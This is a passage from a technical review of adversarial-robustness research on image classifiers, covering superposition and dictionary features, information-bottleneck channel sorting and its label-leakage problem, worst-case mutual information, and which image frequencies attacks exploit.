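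In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same networks and measure to study which features disappear. Elimadi compared standard and adversarial training at four sparsity levels, with between 78% and 90% of the input values set to zero. In adversarial training, half the loss came from clean inputs and half from inputs perturbed by a one-step ℓ2 attack. A feature counted as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01.

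In the first experiment, all 100 features had the same distribution, yet adversarial training dropped more of them than standard training at every sparsity level. Elimadi attributes this to distinct classes of feature. These data had no such classes, so it seems that adversarial training can drop features without them.

The second experiment used data with known groups. Elimadi randomly chose 30 features as "robust" and multiplied their values by 6.0, and multiplied the values of the other 70, the "non-robust" ones, by 0.2. Adversarial training kept the 30 robust features and dropped all 70 non-robust ones at all four sparsity levels. Standard training dropped no features at the two highest sparsity levels, so low amplitude alone doesn't explain why adversarial training dropped the non-robust features there.

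Elimadi admits that these groups only approximate the robust and non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. The networks reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them, so there are no labels with which to define usefulness or robust usefulness. Elimadi uses amplitude as a proxy for both.

The construction of the data also makes the result close to inevitable. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for these data. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the adversary can erase or fake one with less than a quarter of its budget. An active robust feature is at least 4.7, far too large for the adversary to erase or fake. The data thus have a built-in gap between the two groups of features, which researchers would have to find in a real network. The experiment shows that adversarial training responds to such a gap, but it is no evidence that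 image classifiers have one.

Elimadi also reports that dropped features overlap more with other features than kept ones do. This is hard to interpret, because a dropped feature's column is almost zero, and rescaling it to full length gives it a nearly arbitrary direction.

### Superposition in real image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the adversarially trained networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other cause, but activations that vary mainly along a few directions are also easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap.

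Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They compute each dictionary feature's share p_i of the total activation and define the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

Three dictionary features with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 count as 2.83 effective features. Dividing the number of effective features, F, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

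Adversarial training tended to raise F for easy tasks and wide networks, and to lower it for hard tasks and narrow ones. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Gorton and Lewis's result may still fit this pattern, since ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is a harder task. Bereska and colleagues warn that F depends on the autoencoder's settings and is better for comparisons than for absolute counts. F also doesn't measure which features are fragile, so a higher F could mean more robust features or more fragile ones.

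### A spectrum of complexity among 10,000 directions

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) scored 10,000 dictionary features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet, about five for each of the layer's 2,048 neurons. They extracted these features with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of dictionary directions using no negative numbers. The rebuilt activations led to the same prediction as the originals more than 99% of the time.

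A feature's complexity is

1 − average over layers of I(layer → feature),

where I measures how well a linear readout of that layer predicts the feature's final value. A feature that early layers already reveal has low complexity, and one that only appears near the end has high complexity. The scores formed a spectrum. Detectors of grass, sky and other colours were at the simple end, and detectors of whiskers and insect legs at the complex end. Simple features tended to contribute more to the class scores, but removing the complex ones together still lowered accuracy.

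Fel and colleagues measured robustness in an appendix, but only to random noise. They added Gaussian noise at three strengths to 2,000 images, with 100 noisy copies each time, and computed the variance of each feature's value. More complex features varied more. They did not divide the variance by the feature's normal spread, which can distort comparisons. However, a larger spread would make a feature look both simpler and more sensitive, which is the reverse of the reported trend, so differences in spread probably don't explain it.

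Fel and colleagues did not search for the worst perturbation, so their results don't give a critical radius. Their importance score measures how much a feature contributes to a class score, whether or not that class is correct, so it doesn't measure usefulness. They found a continuous spectrum of complexity, but this doesn't show whether robustness is also continuous.

### Fragile activations and fragile encoders

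A dictionary feature can change under attack because the network's activations move a long way or because the encoder turns a small movement into a large change. Suppose an encoder keeps only the two largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the entries are 1.00, 0.90 and 0.89. Raising the third by 0.02 moves it into second place, so the encoder sets the 0.90 entry to zero. A score for that feature would show a large drop even though the activations hardly moved.

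Fel and colleagues' factorisation has a similar weakness, since it fits all the entries jointly, so a change in one can alter the others. In a plain ReLU autoencoder, each entry depends only on its own weighted sum of the activations. But training on clean images does little to stop the encoder from giving weight to directions in which the activations usually vary only slightly, and an attack may push them much further than usual in those directions.

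The clearest evidence of fragile encoders comes from language models, not image classifiers. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that very small changes to a text could greatly alter which dictionary features were active. Linear classifiers trained on the model's own activations still detected the text's general subject or tone almost as often as before. This suggests that much of the instability comes from the encoder. But the check covered only one broad property per dataset, so the activations may have changed in other ways.

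The same ambiguity affects another result from Gorton and Lewis. PGD raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage of their ResNet-18 from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. They interpret the PGD increase as the attack exploiting interference, but it may partly occur because the encoder receives activations unlike any in its training data.

Researchers could separate the two sources by attacking each dictionary feature twice, once through the full encoder and once through a fixed projection of the activations onto the feature's dictionary direction. If only the score from the full encoder drops sharply, the encoder is the more likely source.

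No vision study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored individual dictionary features for both correlation with the label and worst-case sensitivity. Gorton and Lewis count active features but don't score them individually. Stevinson and colleagues study class directions and report only preliminary results for autoencoders. Elimadi leaves tests on real networks to future work. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* finds that classifiers are more robust to attack when each input projection uses only a few pixels, but it scores whole classifiers rather than individual features.

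Comparing standard and adversarially trained networks would also be difficult, because the entries of separately trained dictionaries have no natural one-to-one match. Bereska and colleagues propose training one dictionary jointly on both networks, which could show whether adversarial training adds robust variants of existing features or replaces the fragile ones.

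## Separating features with information measures

The correlation that defines usefulness misses some ways a feature can predict the label. Suppose a feature takes middling values on cats and either very high or very low values on aeroplanes. Its correlation with the label can be zero even though its value always determines the class. Mutual information, a measure from information theory, detects any kind of dependence. Researchers have used it to sort a layer's channels into robust and non-robust ones, and to measure how much information an attack can remove from a feature.

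### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), so two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a feature Z and the label is the average reduction in that uncertainty from seeing the feature:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

Suppose a feature has only two values and is high on 90% of cats and 10% of aeroplanes. If the two classes are equally common, seeing the feature reduces uncertainty about the class from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. With 75% and 25% it would be 0.19 bits, and with 50% on both it would be zero. A feature that is high on 10% of cats and 90% of aeroplanes also carries 0.53 bits. An attack that reverses a feature's correlation with the label can therefore leave the mutual information unchanged, even though the feature's robust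 usefulness becomes negative.

The information bottleneck is a rule for deciding what a representation Z of a picture X should keep. It maximises

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X),

where β is the price of each bit that Z keeps about the picture. Take four equally common kinds of picture, cats and aeroplanes against either grass or sky, with the animal or vehicle as the label:

| What Z keeps | I(Z; Y) | I(Z; X) | Score at β = 0.3 | Score at β = 1.5 |
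|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and background | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Object only | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a moderate penalty on retained information, it is best to drop the background and keep the object, but if the penalty is too high, it is best to keep nothing.

### Sorting channels by how much noise they receive

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, which they first presented at a 2021 conference, apply this idea to the last convolutional layer of a trained network. They first train the network adversarially at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255) and then freeze it. The sorting runs separately for every picture:

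1. Compute the layer's activations and each channel's natural variance, σ²_z,k for channel k. In the published algorithm this appears to be the variance over positions within that one picture.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the activations, with a separate noise size σ_k for each channel, and let the rest of the network classify the result.
3. Adjust the noise sizes for 200 steps to minimise the loss

   −log p(true label) + β · ½ Σ_k [σ²_z,k / σ²_k + log(σ²_k / σ²_z,k) − 1].

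4. Set a threshold T equal to the largest natural variance of any channel. Call a channel robust if σ²_k > T and non-robust otherwise.

The logarithm of the true label's probability is the usual cross-entropy loss. The sum over channels is an information penalty, which is zero when every channel's noise matches its natural variance and grows as the two differ more. Kim and colleagues reason that a channel that still predicts the label under heavy noise should also withstand an attack.

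To score each group, they set the other group's channels to zero and pass the rest through the remaining layers. For attacked pictures, they reuse the masks fitted to the clean versions. These are the accuracies for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with β = 0.3:

| Pictures | All channels | "Robust" channels | Remaining channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| FGSM | 51.28% | 99.58% | 22.82% |
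| PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that robust and non-robust features both exist inside the network and that non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples. The pattern also holds for a larger network and other datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 classifies 33.98% of clean pictures correctly with all its channels and 83.11% with the "robust" ones.

### Label information in the masks

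These accuracies are too high to plausibly come from the channels alone. The full network misclassifies 20.27% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, but the "robust" channels misclassify only 0.13%, so the masks correct at least 99% of the network's mistakes. The masked VGG-16 scores 99.38% under PGD, while the best model on RobustBench scores 73.71% under AutoAttack, a stricter attack.

The likely explanation is that the loss contains the true label of the picture being tested. *Robust Proxy* (Lee and Ro, 2023), a later paper from the same laboratory, states explicitly that the label is the ground-truth label. Suppose three channels contribute to the class scores for a picture of a ship. Channel A adds 3 to "ship", B adds 4 to "aeroplane", and C adds 1 to each. The network predicts "aeroplane", by 5 to 4. A mask that deletes B changes the prediction to "ship", by 4 to 1. A mask fitted with the label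 "aeroplane" could instead delete A, and the prediction would be "aeroplane", by 5 to 1. The picture and the network are the same in both cases, so the prediction comes from the mask.

The value of a channel masked in this way depends on the label as well as the input, so the channel is not a feature as defined at the start. The same channel can also count as robust for one image and non-robust for another.

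Researchers who study explanations of network decisions call this problem label leakage. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) counts a selection method as leaking if knowing which features it selected changes the probability of a label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that a selection made with the true label can predict that label better than the full set of inputs does. In their example, a patient's hospital notes imply a 55% chance of readmission, but leaving out the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%.

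Jethani and colleagues also prove that features selected without the label cannot beat the full set on average, assuming the predictor makes the best possible use of its input. A real network can gain a little from deleting features, as with Robust Feature Inference, but these masks raise accuracy by much more: 20 points on clean images and 55 under PGD.

The shape of a mask can also leak the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task in which the label is the side of the picture that contains an object. If a mask hides the object, a retrained classifier can predict the label from the position of the masked area. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a similar failure in which one network selects inputs for another and encodes the label in its choice. Kim and colleagues did not retrain their network,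 so it could not have learned such a code. Their masks probably leak the label by removing channels that favour other classes.

This explanation is an inference from the loss function, since nobody seems to have published a control for it. The only published criticism appears to be a passing remark by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, that features selected by channel are "not purified". They do not mention the label. Their own method trains a separate encoder for robust features and needs no label at test time. It reaches 83.52% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 57.97% under PGD, which are ordinary figures for an adversarially trained network. This is only circumstantial evidence that the label accounts for the rest, because the architectures differ.

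A direct test would be to fit the masks with a deliberately wrong label. If the "robust" channels then gave that label almost every time, the answer would be coming from the masks. One could also choose a single fixed set of channels on training images and score it on held-out ones.

The same doubt applies to another of Kim and colleagues' main results. They fitted new masks to adversarial images that fooled VGG-16. With PGD attacks, the non-robust channels alone reproduced the network's wrong answer 93.43% of the time. But if the fit moves the channels that favour the true label into the "robust" group, the remaining channels will favour the wrong answer whether or not they are fragile.

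The same problem affects Lee and Ro's pixel-level experiment, which uses the separation to fit a small helpful perturbation to each test picture, again with the picture's true label in the loss. Adding these perturbations raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 46.5% to 75.3%. They could have done this simply by making each picture look more like its known class.

### What the fitted noise measures

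Even without leakage, the threshold would count a channel as robust when adding noise to it helps the network give the right answer, not when the channel merely tolerates noise. A channel's information penalty is smallest when the noise equals the channel's natural variance, which by definition is at most T. Once the fit has settled, the noise can therefore stay above T only if it lowers the cross-entropy.

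In a layer where T is 2, a channel with a natural variance of 0.5 counts as robust only if its fitted noise exceeds four times its natural variance. That much noise adds about 0.32 to the sum, or 0.1 after multiplying by β = 0.3, so the fitted noise will get that high only if the extra noise lowers the cross-entropy by at least 0.1. A channel that the later layers ignore would tolerate any amount of noise, but its fitted noise would settle at its natural variance, and the method would classify it as non-robust.

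Noise can help because later steps may turn it into a higher average value. For example, if a channel has a value of 0 and noise of either +2 or −2, a ReLU outputs 2 or 0, so the average rises from 0 to 1. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values and normally follows the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, has a similar effect. The fit would then give the most noise to channels that favour the true label, which would explain why those channels alone classify almost perfectly.

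Even a better criterion that did measure tolerance of random noise would give little information about the worst case. Adding noise to a channel's activation tests how much the prediction depends on that channel, not how much a change in the image can alter the activation. These two measures can rank neurons in opposite orders, as the earlier comparison of sensitivity scores showed. Independent noise across channels also mostly cancels out, as random pixel noise does, while an attack's changes can add up.

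The use of noise as a rough guide has some support. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, argue that image noise mainly corrupts non-robust features, while fog and contrast changes mainly corrupt robust ones. Their argument concerns noise in pixels, which passes through the whole network, rather than noise added to the last layer.

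The division also depends on β. As Kim and colleagues raised β, fewer channels counted as robust, and the accuracy of that group first rose and then fell. Beyond β = 5, the group labelled non-robust was more accurate in some networks. Kim and colleagues chose β for CIFAR-10 using these same results, which favours a value that separates the groups clearly. As with any fixed cut-off, the split itself is not evidence that there are two kinds of feature.

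Kim and colleagues report in an appendix that the method fails to separate the groups as expected in networks with standard training. The "robust" group was much smaller than the other and less accurate. They attribute this to standard networks' reliance on useful non-robust features, which fits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. But a small group of channels may be inaccurate because the mask has deleted most of the layer. A comparison with random groups of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but Kim and colleagues do not report one.

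### An attack on the non-robust channels

Kim and colleagues also use the masks to build an attack that searches for a small perturbation that both causes an error and increases the gradient of the loss with respect to the non-robust channels. An attacker may know the true label, so leakage is not an objection here. The attack lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained VGG-16 to 27.4%, compared with 44.7% for PGD and 42.0% for AutoAttack.

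PGD and AutoAttack had an ℓ∞ budget, while the new attack limited the ℓ2 size of the change, so those comparisons are not direct. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a fairer comparison because it used the same ℓ2 settings, and it left accuracy at 40.3%. The baselines may also be unreliable, because FAB alone lowered accuracy to 40.9%, further than AutoAttack did, even though AutoAttack includes FAB.

Kim and colleagues also tested a variant of the attack that increases the gradients of the "robust" channels instead, which gives better evidence about the channels themselves. Accuracy fell to 35.9%, still below the Carlini–Wagner figure. For a larger network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, accuracy was 13.4% under the original attack and 15.6% under the variant. Attacking through the "robust" channels is therefore nearly as damaging in some networks, which suggests that the two groups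 of channels differ at most in degree.

### Worst-case mutual information

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, avoid label leakage by leaving the label out of the score. They measure the information that a representation g carries about its input, and define its vulnerability as the most that an adversary can remove:

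RV_ε(g) = max over allowed X′ of [I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′))].

Here X is the distribution of clean images, and X′ is any distribution produced by moving each image by at most ε. The representation can be a whole layer or a single neuron.

A feature that is +1 on half of the pictures and −1 on the other half carries 1 bit about the picture. If an adversary can move 30% of all pictures from −1 to +1, the feature will be +1 on 80% of pictures and carry only 0.72 bits, so its vulnerability is at least 0.28 bits. Unlike the adversary in the definition of robust usefulness, this one ignores the label and pushes every picture in the same direction to make the output uninformative.

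Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its vulnerability, nor does rotating a layer's axes change the vulnerability of the whole layer. The score therefore avoids two of the problems with raw sensitivity. However, a feature with low vulnerability isn't necessarily useful, since it might reliably detect an irrelevant background.

Zhu and colleagues prove that worst-case information limits the accuracy of any classifier built on the representation. With equally common classes, accuracy under attack is at most

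(worst-case information + log 2) / log(number of classes).

The class scores of one adversarially trained network carried an estimated 1.08 nats of information (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). With ten classes, this limits accuracy to (1.08 + 0.69)/2.30, or 77%. The network's actual accuracy under attack was around 50%. For standard networks, the estimated information was close to zero, which limits accuracy to 30%. Their actual accuracy was also close to zero.

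The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the information, and information is very hard to estimate. Zhu and colleagues train a second network to distinguish a picture paired with its own output from a picture paired with another picture's output. The better it does this, the higher the estimated information. They alternate this training with PGD steps that perturb the pictures to lower the estimate. This search, which they call heuristic, takes seven steps for CIFAR-10. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information that survives an attack, because an imperfect search overstates that information and a second network that is too weak understates it.

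Features that take continuous values pose a deeper difficulty. If 10,000 test pictures all produce different class scores, the scores identify each picture exactly, so they carry log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, of information about which picture produced them. Slightly perturbed pictures will usually produce different scores too, so the exact vulnerability on that test set could be almost zero even for a fragile network. Zhu and colleagues' estimates for clean pictures reach only 1.75 nats, so they seem to measure how much information the second network can extract rather than the mutual information itself.

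The estimates still tracked robustness across several architectures on CIFAR-10, where networks with less vulnerable class scores tended to lose less accuracy under attack. Zhu and colleagues also trained a representation, without labels, to keep its worst-case information high. A classifier trained on this representation with clean images reached 14.1% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 0.2% for one using a representation trained to maximise ordinary mutual information.

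Zhu and colleagues also scored single neurons, using all 128 channels in the second convolutional layer of a small network and averaging over two standard and two adversarially trained copies. The channels of the adversarially trained copies were less vulnerable, even this early in the network, and they report a clearer difference in higher layers. Like the attacks on single units by Guo and colleagues, this result supports the view that adversarial training changes the features themselves, but it does not show whether the channels within a network fall into separate groups.

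Zhu and colleagues go further and suggest that every neuron needs enough worst-case information for the network to be robust. They argue that a layer's information cannot exceed the sum of its neurons' information if the neurons are independent given the image. But a few informative neurons can make up for many uninformative ones. The inequality also applies to only one perturbed distribution at a time, and different neurons may have their worst cases under different attacks. As with robust usefulness, the sum of those worst cases can therefore be less than the information the layer keeps under any single attack.

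## Which image frequencies predict the label and which are easily perturbed

Some research measures which spatial frequencies in an image the network uses, instead of studying neurons, directions or dictionary features inside the network. High frequencies carry fine detail that people barely notice, so a popular hypothesis is that non-robust features are high-frequency. If that were true, researchers could identify fragile features by their frequency content, without attacking each one.

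### Splitting a picture into waves

The Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves, which look like evenly spaced light and dark stripes. For one colour channel x of N by N pixels, it computes

F(u, v) = Σ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N),

where the sum runs over the pixel positions (m, n), and u and v count how many times the wave repeats across the picture in each direction. The size of F(u, v) is the wave's amplitude, and its angle (the phase) determines where the stripes fall. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies make up fine texture. Some studies use the discrete cosine transform (DCT) instead, which is similar but needs only real numbers.

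The transform preserves Euclidean length up to a constant, so an ℓ2 budget lets the adversary change a low-frequency wave as much as a high-frequency one. But natural pictures vary far more at low frequencies, which gives the hypothesis some theoretical support. As with Goh's singular vectors, a feature that measures only the strength of one wave has a critical radius of ρs, where s is the standard deviation of that strength across pictures. With ρ = 0.2, the critical radius is 2 for a low-frequency wave with s = 10 and 0.04 for a high-frequency wave with s = 0.2. The variation falls off gradually as frequency rises, so the critical radii of equally useful waves would form a continuum. However, trained networks rarely compute features this simple.

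### Filtering tests

A low-pass filter keeps only the frequencies inside a central square of the spectrum, k coefficients wide. A high-pass filter keeps only the highest frequencies. Training and testing a network on filtered pictures measures how well the remaining frequencies can predict the label. Filtering only the test pictures measures how much an already trained network depends on what the filter removed.

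Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet images. Accuracy was above 30% with low-pass filtered images that looked like blobs of colour, and about 50% with high-pass filtered images whose content was nearly invisible. Both low and high frequencies therefore help predict the label. Yin and colleagues think the nearly invisible detail is probably related to the imperceptible but predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

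Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One had standard training, one had standard training on low-pass pictures with k = 16, and one had adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy on filtered test pictures, and under a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 20 | No filter | PGD |
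|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.93% | 46.71% | 80.58% | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| On low-pass pictures | 45.29% | 91.45% | 92.02% | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 57.82% | 78.63% | 80.71% | 81.98% | 51.69% |

At k = 16, the filter keeps a quarter of the coefficients. The standard network's accuracy falls by half, but the second network gets 91.45% on the same filtered images. The low frequencies therefore contain almost all the information needed to classify CIFAR-10, and the standard network loses accuracy because it has learned to rely on the higher frequencies as well. The adversarially trained network loses only about three points, so it makes little use of high frequencies.

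Current image encoders also capture useful high-frequency detail. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the outputs of frozen encoders, using 16 images per class from 11 datasets. The images contained only frequencies of at least 32 cycles per image. Average accuracy was higher with encoders trained on images alone (56.1% for DINOv3 and 49.5% for DINOv2) than with encoders trained on images paired with text (44.7% for SigLIP and 36.7% for CLIP). Bensaid and colleagues did not attack the encoders, so these figures measure only usefulness.

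### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues also devised a perturbation test. For each frequency (i, j), they take a single wave U of length one and compute

x + r · v · U,

where v is the size of the perturbation and r is +1 or −1 at random. They perturb each colour channel separately, measure the network's error rate on the perturbed pictures, and plot it at position (i, j). The resulting grid is a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

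On CIFAR-10, with v = 4, the standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. Training on images with random noise added had a similar effect. When Yin and colleagues added random noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

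The same trade-off appears with ordinary image corruptions. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 56.8% to 80.2% on images seen through simulated frosted glass, which disturbs fine detail. But it lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 72.6% on foggy images, where most of the change is at low frequencies.

Heat maps do not measure worst-case robustness. The wave's direction is fixed and its sign is random, so it isn't adapted to the image or the network. The perturbations are also large. On a 32-by-32 channel, a wave with an L2 norm of 4 changes the brightness by up to 45 steps out of 255, while the usual limit for adversarial perturbations is 8. A dark spot on the map means that the network is robust to that one wave, but an attack that combines many waves could still succeed.

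### Why removing high frequencies does not help

Yin and colleagues found that their standard network was fragile at nearly every frequency, so they argue that JPEG compression shouldn't be expected to work as a defence. Several researchers had proposed it because it discards fine detail, and a low-pass filter would be effective if fragile features were all high-frequency. An adversary who knows about the filter can search for low-frequency perturbations instead.

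Huang and colleagues trained a network on low-pass images, which contain only low frequencies, and its accuracy under PGD was 0.05%. Equivalent networks scored 0.0% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Most of the damage came from the low-frequency part of the perturbations, so low-frequency features can be highly fragile too.

A weaker test can make filtering look effective. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied low-pass filters to adversarial images. As the filter let through more frequencies, the accuracy of standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering can effectively reduce vulnerability. But the attack targeted the unfiltered network, so its perturbations were not optimized to survive filtering. An adaptive attack would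 include the filter in its gradient computation.

The same problem probably affects some results in Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*. Their filter with k = 28 removes less than a quarter of the coefficients, yet it raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 39.78% to 61.06%. Under PGD, accuracy rose by only 0.64 points. The large gain under Carlini–Wagner suggests that the attack's perturbations were barely large enough to cause errors, so removing a small part of them undid many of those errors.

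### Do attacks change low or high frequencies?

Published findings on which image frequencies attacks change seem to contradict each other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, report that attacks on CIFAR-10 images mostly change middle and high frequencies. Huang and colleagues (2022) report mainly low-frequency changes on the same dataset. The two groups attacked different kinds of network and measured the changes differently.

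Wang and colleagues attacked a standard VGG-19 and divided the change in each DCT coefficient by the coefficient's value in the clean picture. This division makes almost any perturbation look high-frequency. For example, if a perturbation has an amplitude of 0.1 at every frequency, and the clean picture has an amplitude of 10 at a low frequency and 0.05 at a high one, the relative change is 1% at the low frequency and 200% at the high one.

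Yin and colleagues report that PGD's perturbations of their standard network were spread evenly over the frequencies in absolute terms, but were more concentrated at high frequencies than natural pictures are. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, and their spectrum resembled that of natural pictures. This agrees with the 2022 result, which comes from absolute amplitudes for an adversarially trained ResNet-20.

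Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that attackers should prefer high frequencies, but it doesn't support that conclusion. They show that the total absolute change in the pixels is at least as large as the change in the lowest Fourier coefficient, which is the sum of all pixel values. They infer that changing low frequencies requires larger pixel changes. But the same bound holds at every frequency, because each coefficient is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of magnitude one.

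Another of their experiments compares robust and non-robust versions of pictures, made by altering a randomly chosen picture until a network represented it like a target picture. This mostly changed low frequencies when the network was adversarially trained and middle frequencies when it was a standard one. The difference is evidence that the two networks respond to different parts of the spectrum, but the heat maps and filtering tests show that the standard network also responds to low frequencies.

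The frequencies to which a network is most sensitive also depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) computed the gradient of a network's highest class score with respect to the perturbation, and took its DCT. In standard networks, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies for CIFAR-10, but at low and middle frequencies for Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Adversarial training shifted it towards low frequencies on CIFAR-10, and concentrated it further at the lower frequencies where it was already strong on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

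Maiya and colleagues then restricted the attack to chosen frequencies. At each PGD step, they transformed the gradient to the frequency domain, deleted the other frequencies, and transformed it back. On CIFAR-10, the standard network was more vulnerable to high-frequency attacks, and the adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks. On the two larger datasets, the same frequencies were the most damaging before and after adversarial training, which improved robustness across the spectrum. The restriction is exact for ℓ2 attacks but only approximate for ℓ∞ attacks, because taking the sign of the gradient turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. Taking the sign may also exaggerate the high frequencies in other studies of ℓ∞ perturbations.

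Huang and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast by filtering the perturbations instead of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part of a perturbation harmed the standard network more than an equally wide low-frequency part, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the low-frequency part was more harmful. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures are the same size, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Maiya and colleagues likewise saw little change when they shrank the larger pictures and retrained.

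The dataset does not fully explain the pattern, although Maiya and colleagues attribute it to the dataset alone. The three CIFAR-10 networks in the 2023 study classified the same pictures but had clearly different perturbation spectra. Architecture seems to matter too. Chen and colleagues found that middle and high frequencies did most of the damage in convolutional networks, while low and middle frequencies already did considerable damage in vision transformers.

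| Study | Network | Dataset | Measure | Frequencies that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | Standard | CIFAR-10 | Change relative to clean picture | Middle and high |
| Yin and colleagues | Standard | CIFAR-10 | Absolute change | None |
| Yin and colleagues | Adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | Absolute change | Low |
| Huang and colleagues, 2022 | Adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | Absolute change | Low |
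| Maiya and colleagues | Standard | CIFAR-10 | Gradient | High |
| Maiya and colleagues | Standard | ImageNet | Gradient | Low and middle |
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | Standard | CIFAR-10 | Damage to accuracy | High |
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | Standard | Tiny ImageNet | Damage to accuracy | Low |

Most of the contradiction disappears when the table separates results by network, dataset and measure. Attacks are high-frequency for standard networks on CIFAR-10, most clearly when the measure is relative, and low-frequency for adversarially trained networks and on some larger datasets.

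### Frequency as a substitute for robustness scores

Even for one network and one dataset, a feature's frequency content is a poor guide to its robustness, because a learned feature usually combines many frequencies. For example, the earlier low-frequency wave with s = 10 would have a critical radius of 6 if its usefulness were 0.6. A feature that got 96% of its variance from this wave and 4% from an unrelated, useless high-frequency wave with s = 0.2 would still have a usefulness of about 0.59. But its standardised gradient norm would be about 1 instead of 0.1, so its critical radius would be only about 0.59. It would look like a low-frequency feature on clean pictures but be about ten times more fragile than the low-frequency wave alone. This is a frequency version of Goh's mixture of a robust feature and a useless fragile one.

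Trained networks seem to combine frequencies. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that let a network recognise a class. They tested combinations because testing one frequency at a time can miss those that matter only together. For some ImageNet classes, about 5% of the spectrum was enough, in both convolutional networks and transformers. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10, they found stripe-like patterns that looked similar but consisted of different frequencies, so the same visual pattern can come from different sets of frequencies.

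Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, measured how well a linear readout of a layer predicts the share of an image's energy in each of 12 frequency bands. In CLIP and DINOv2, readouts from the middle layer predicted every band better than readouts from the output. A single layer therefore carries information about the whole spectrum, but this does not show which frequencies a classifier uses.

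Low frequencies can also be unreliable. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that networks classifying pictures of things such as tissue samples and fabrics based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which mainly reflected shading and camera effects. Removing these frequencies from both training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10%, and by up to 40% on foggy pictures. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP sometimes relied on the same shortcuts. These low-frequency features are therefore fragile in fog, although fog is not an adversarial attack.

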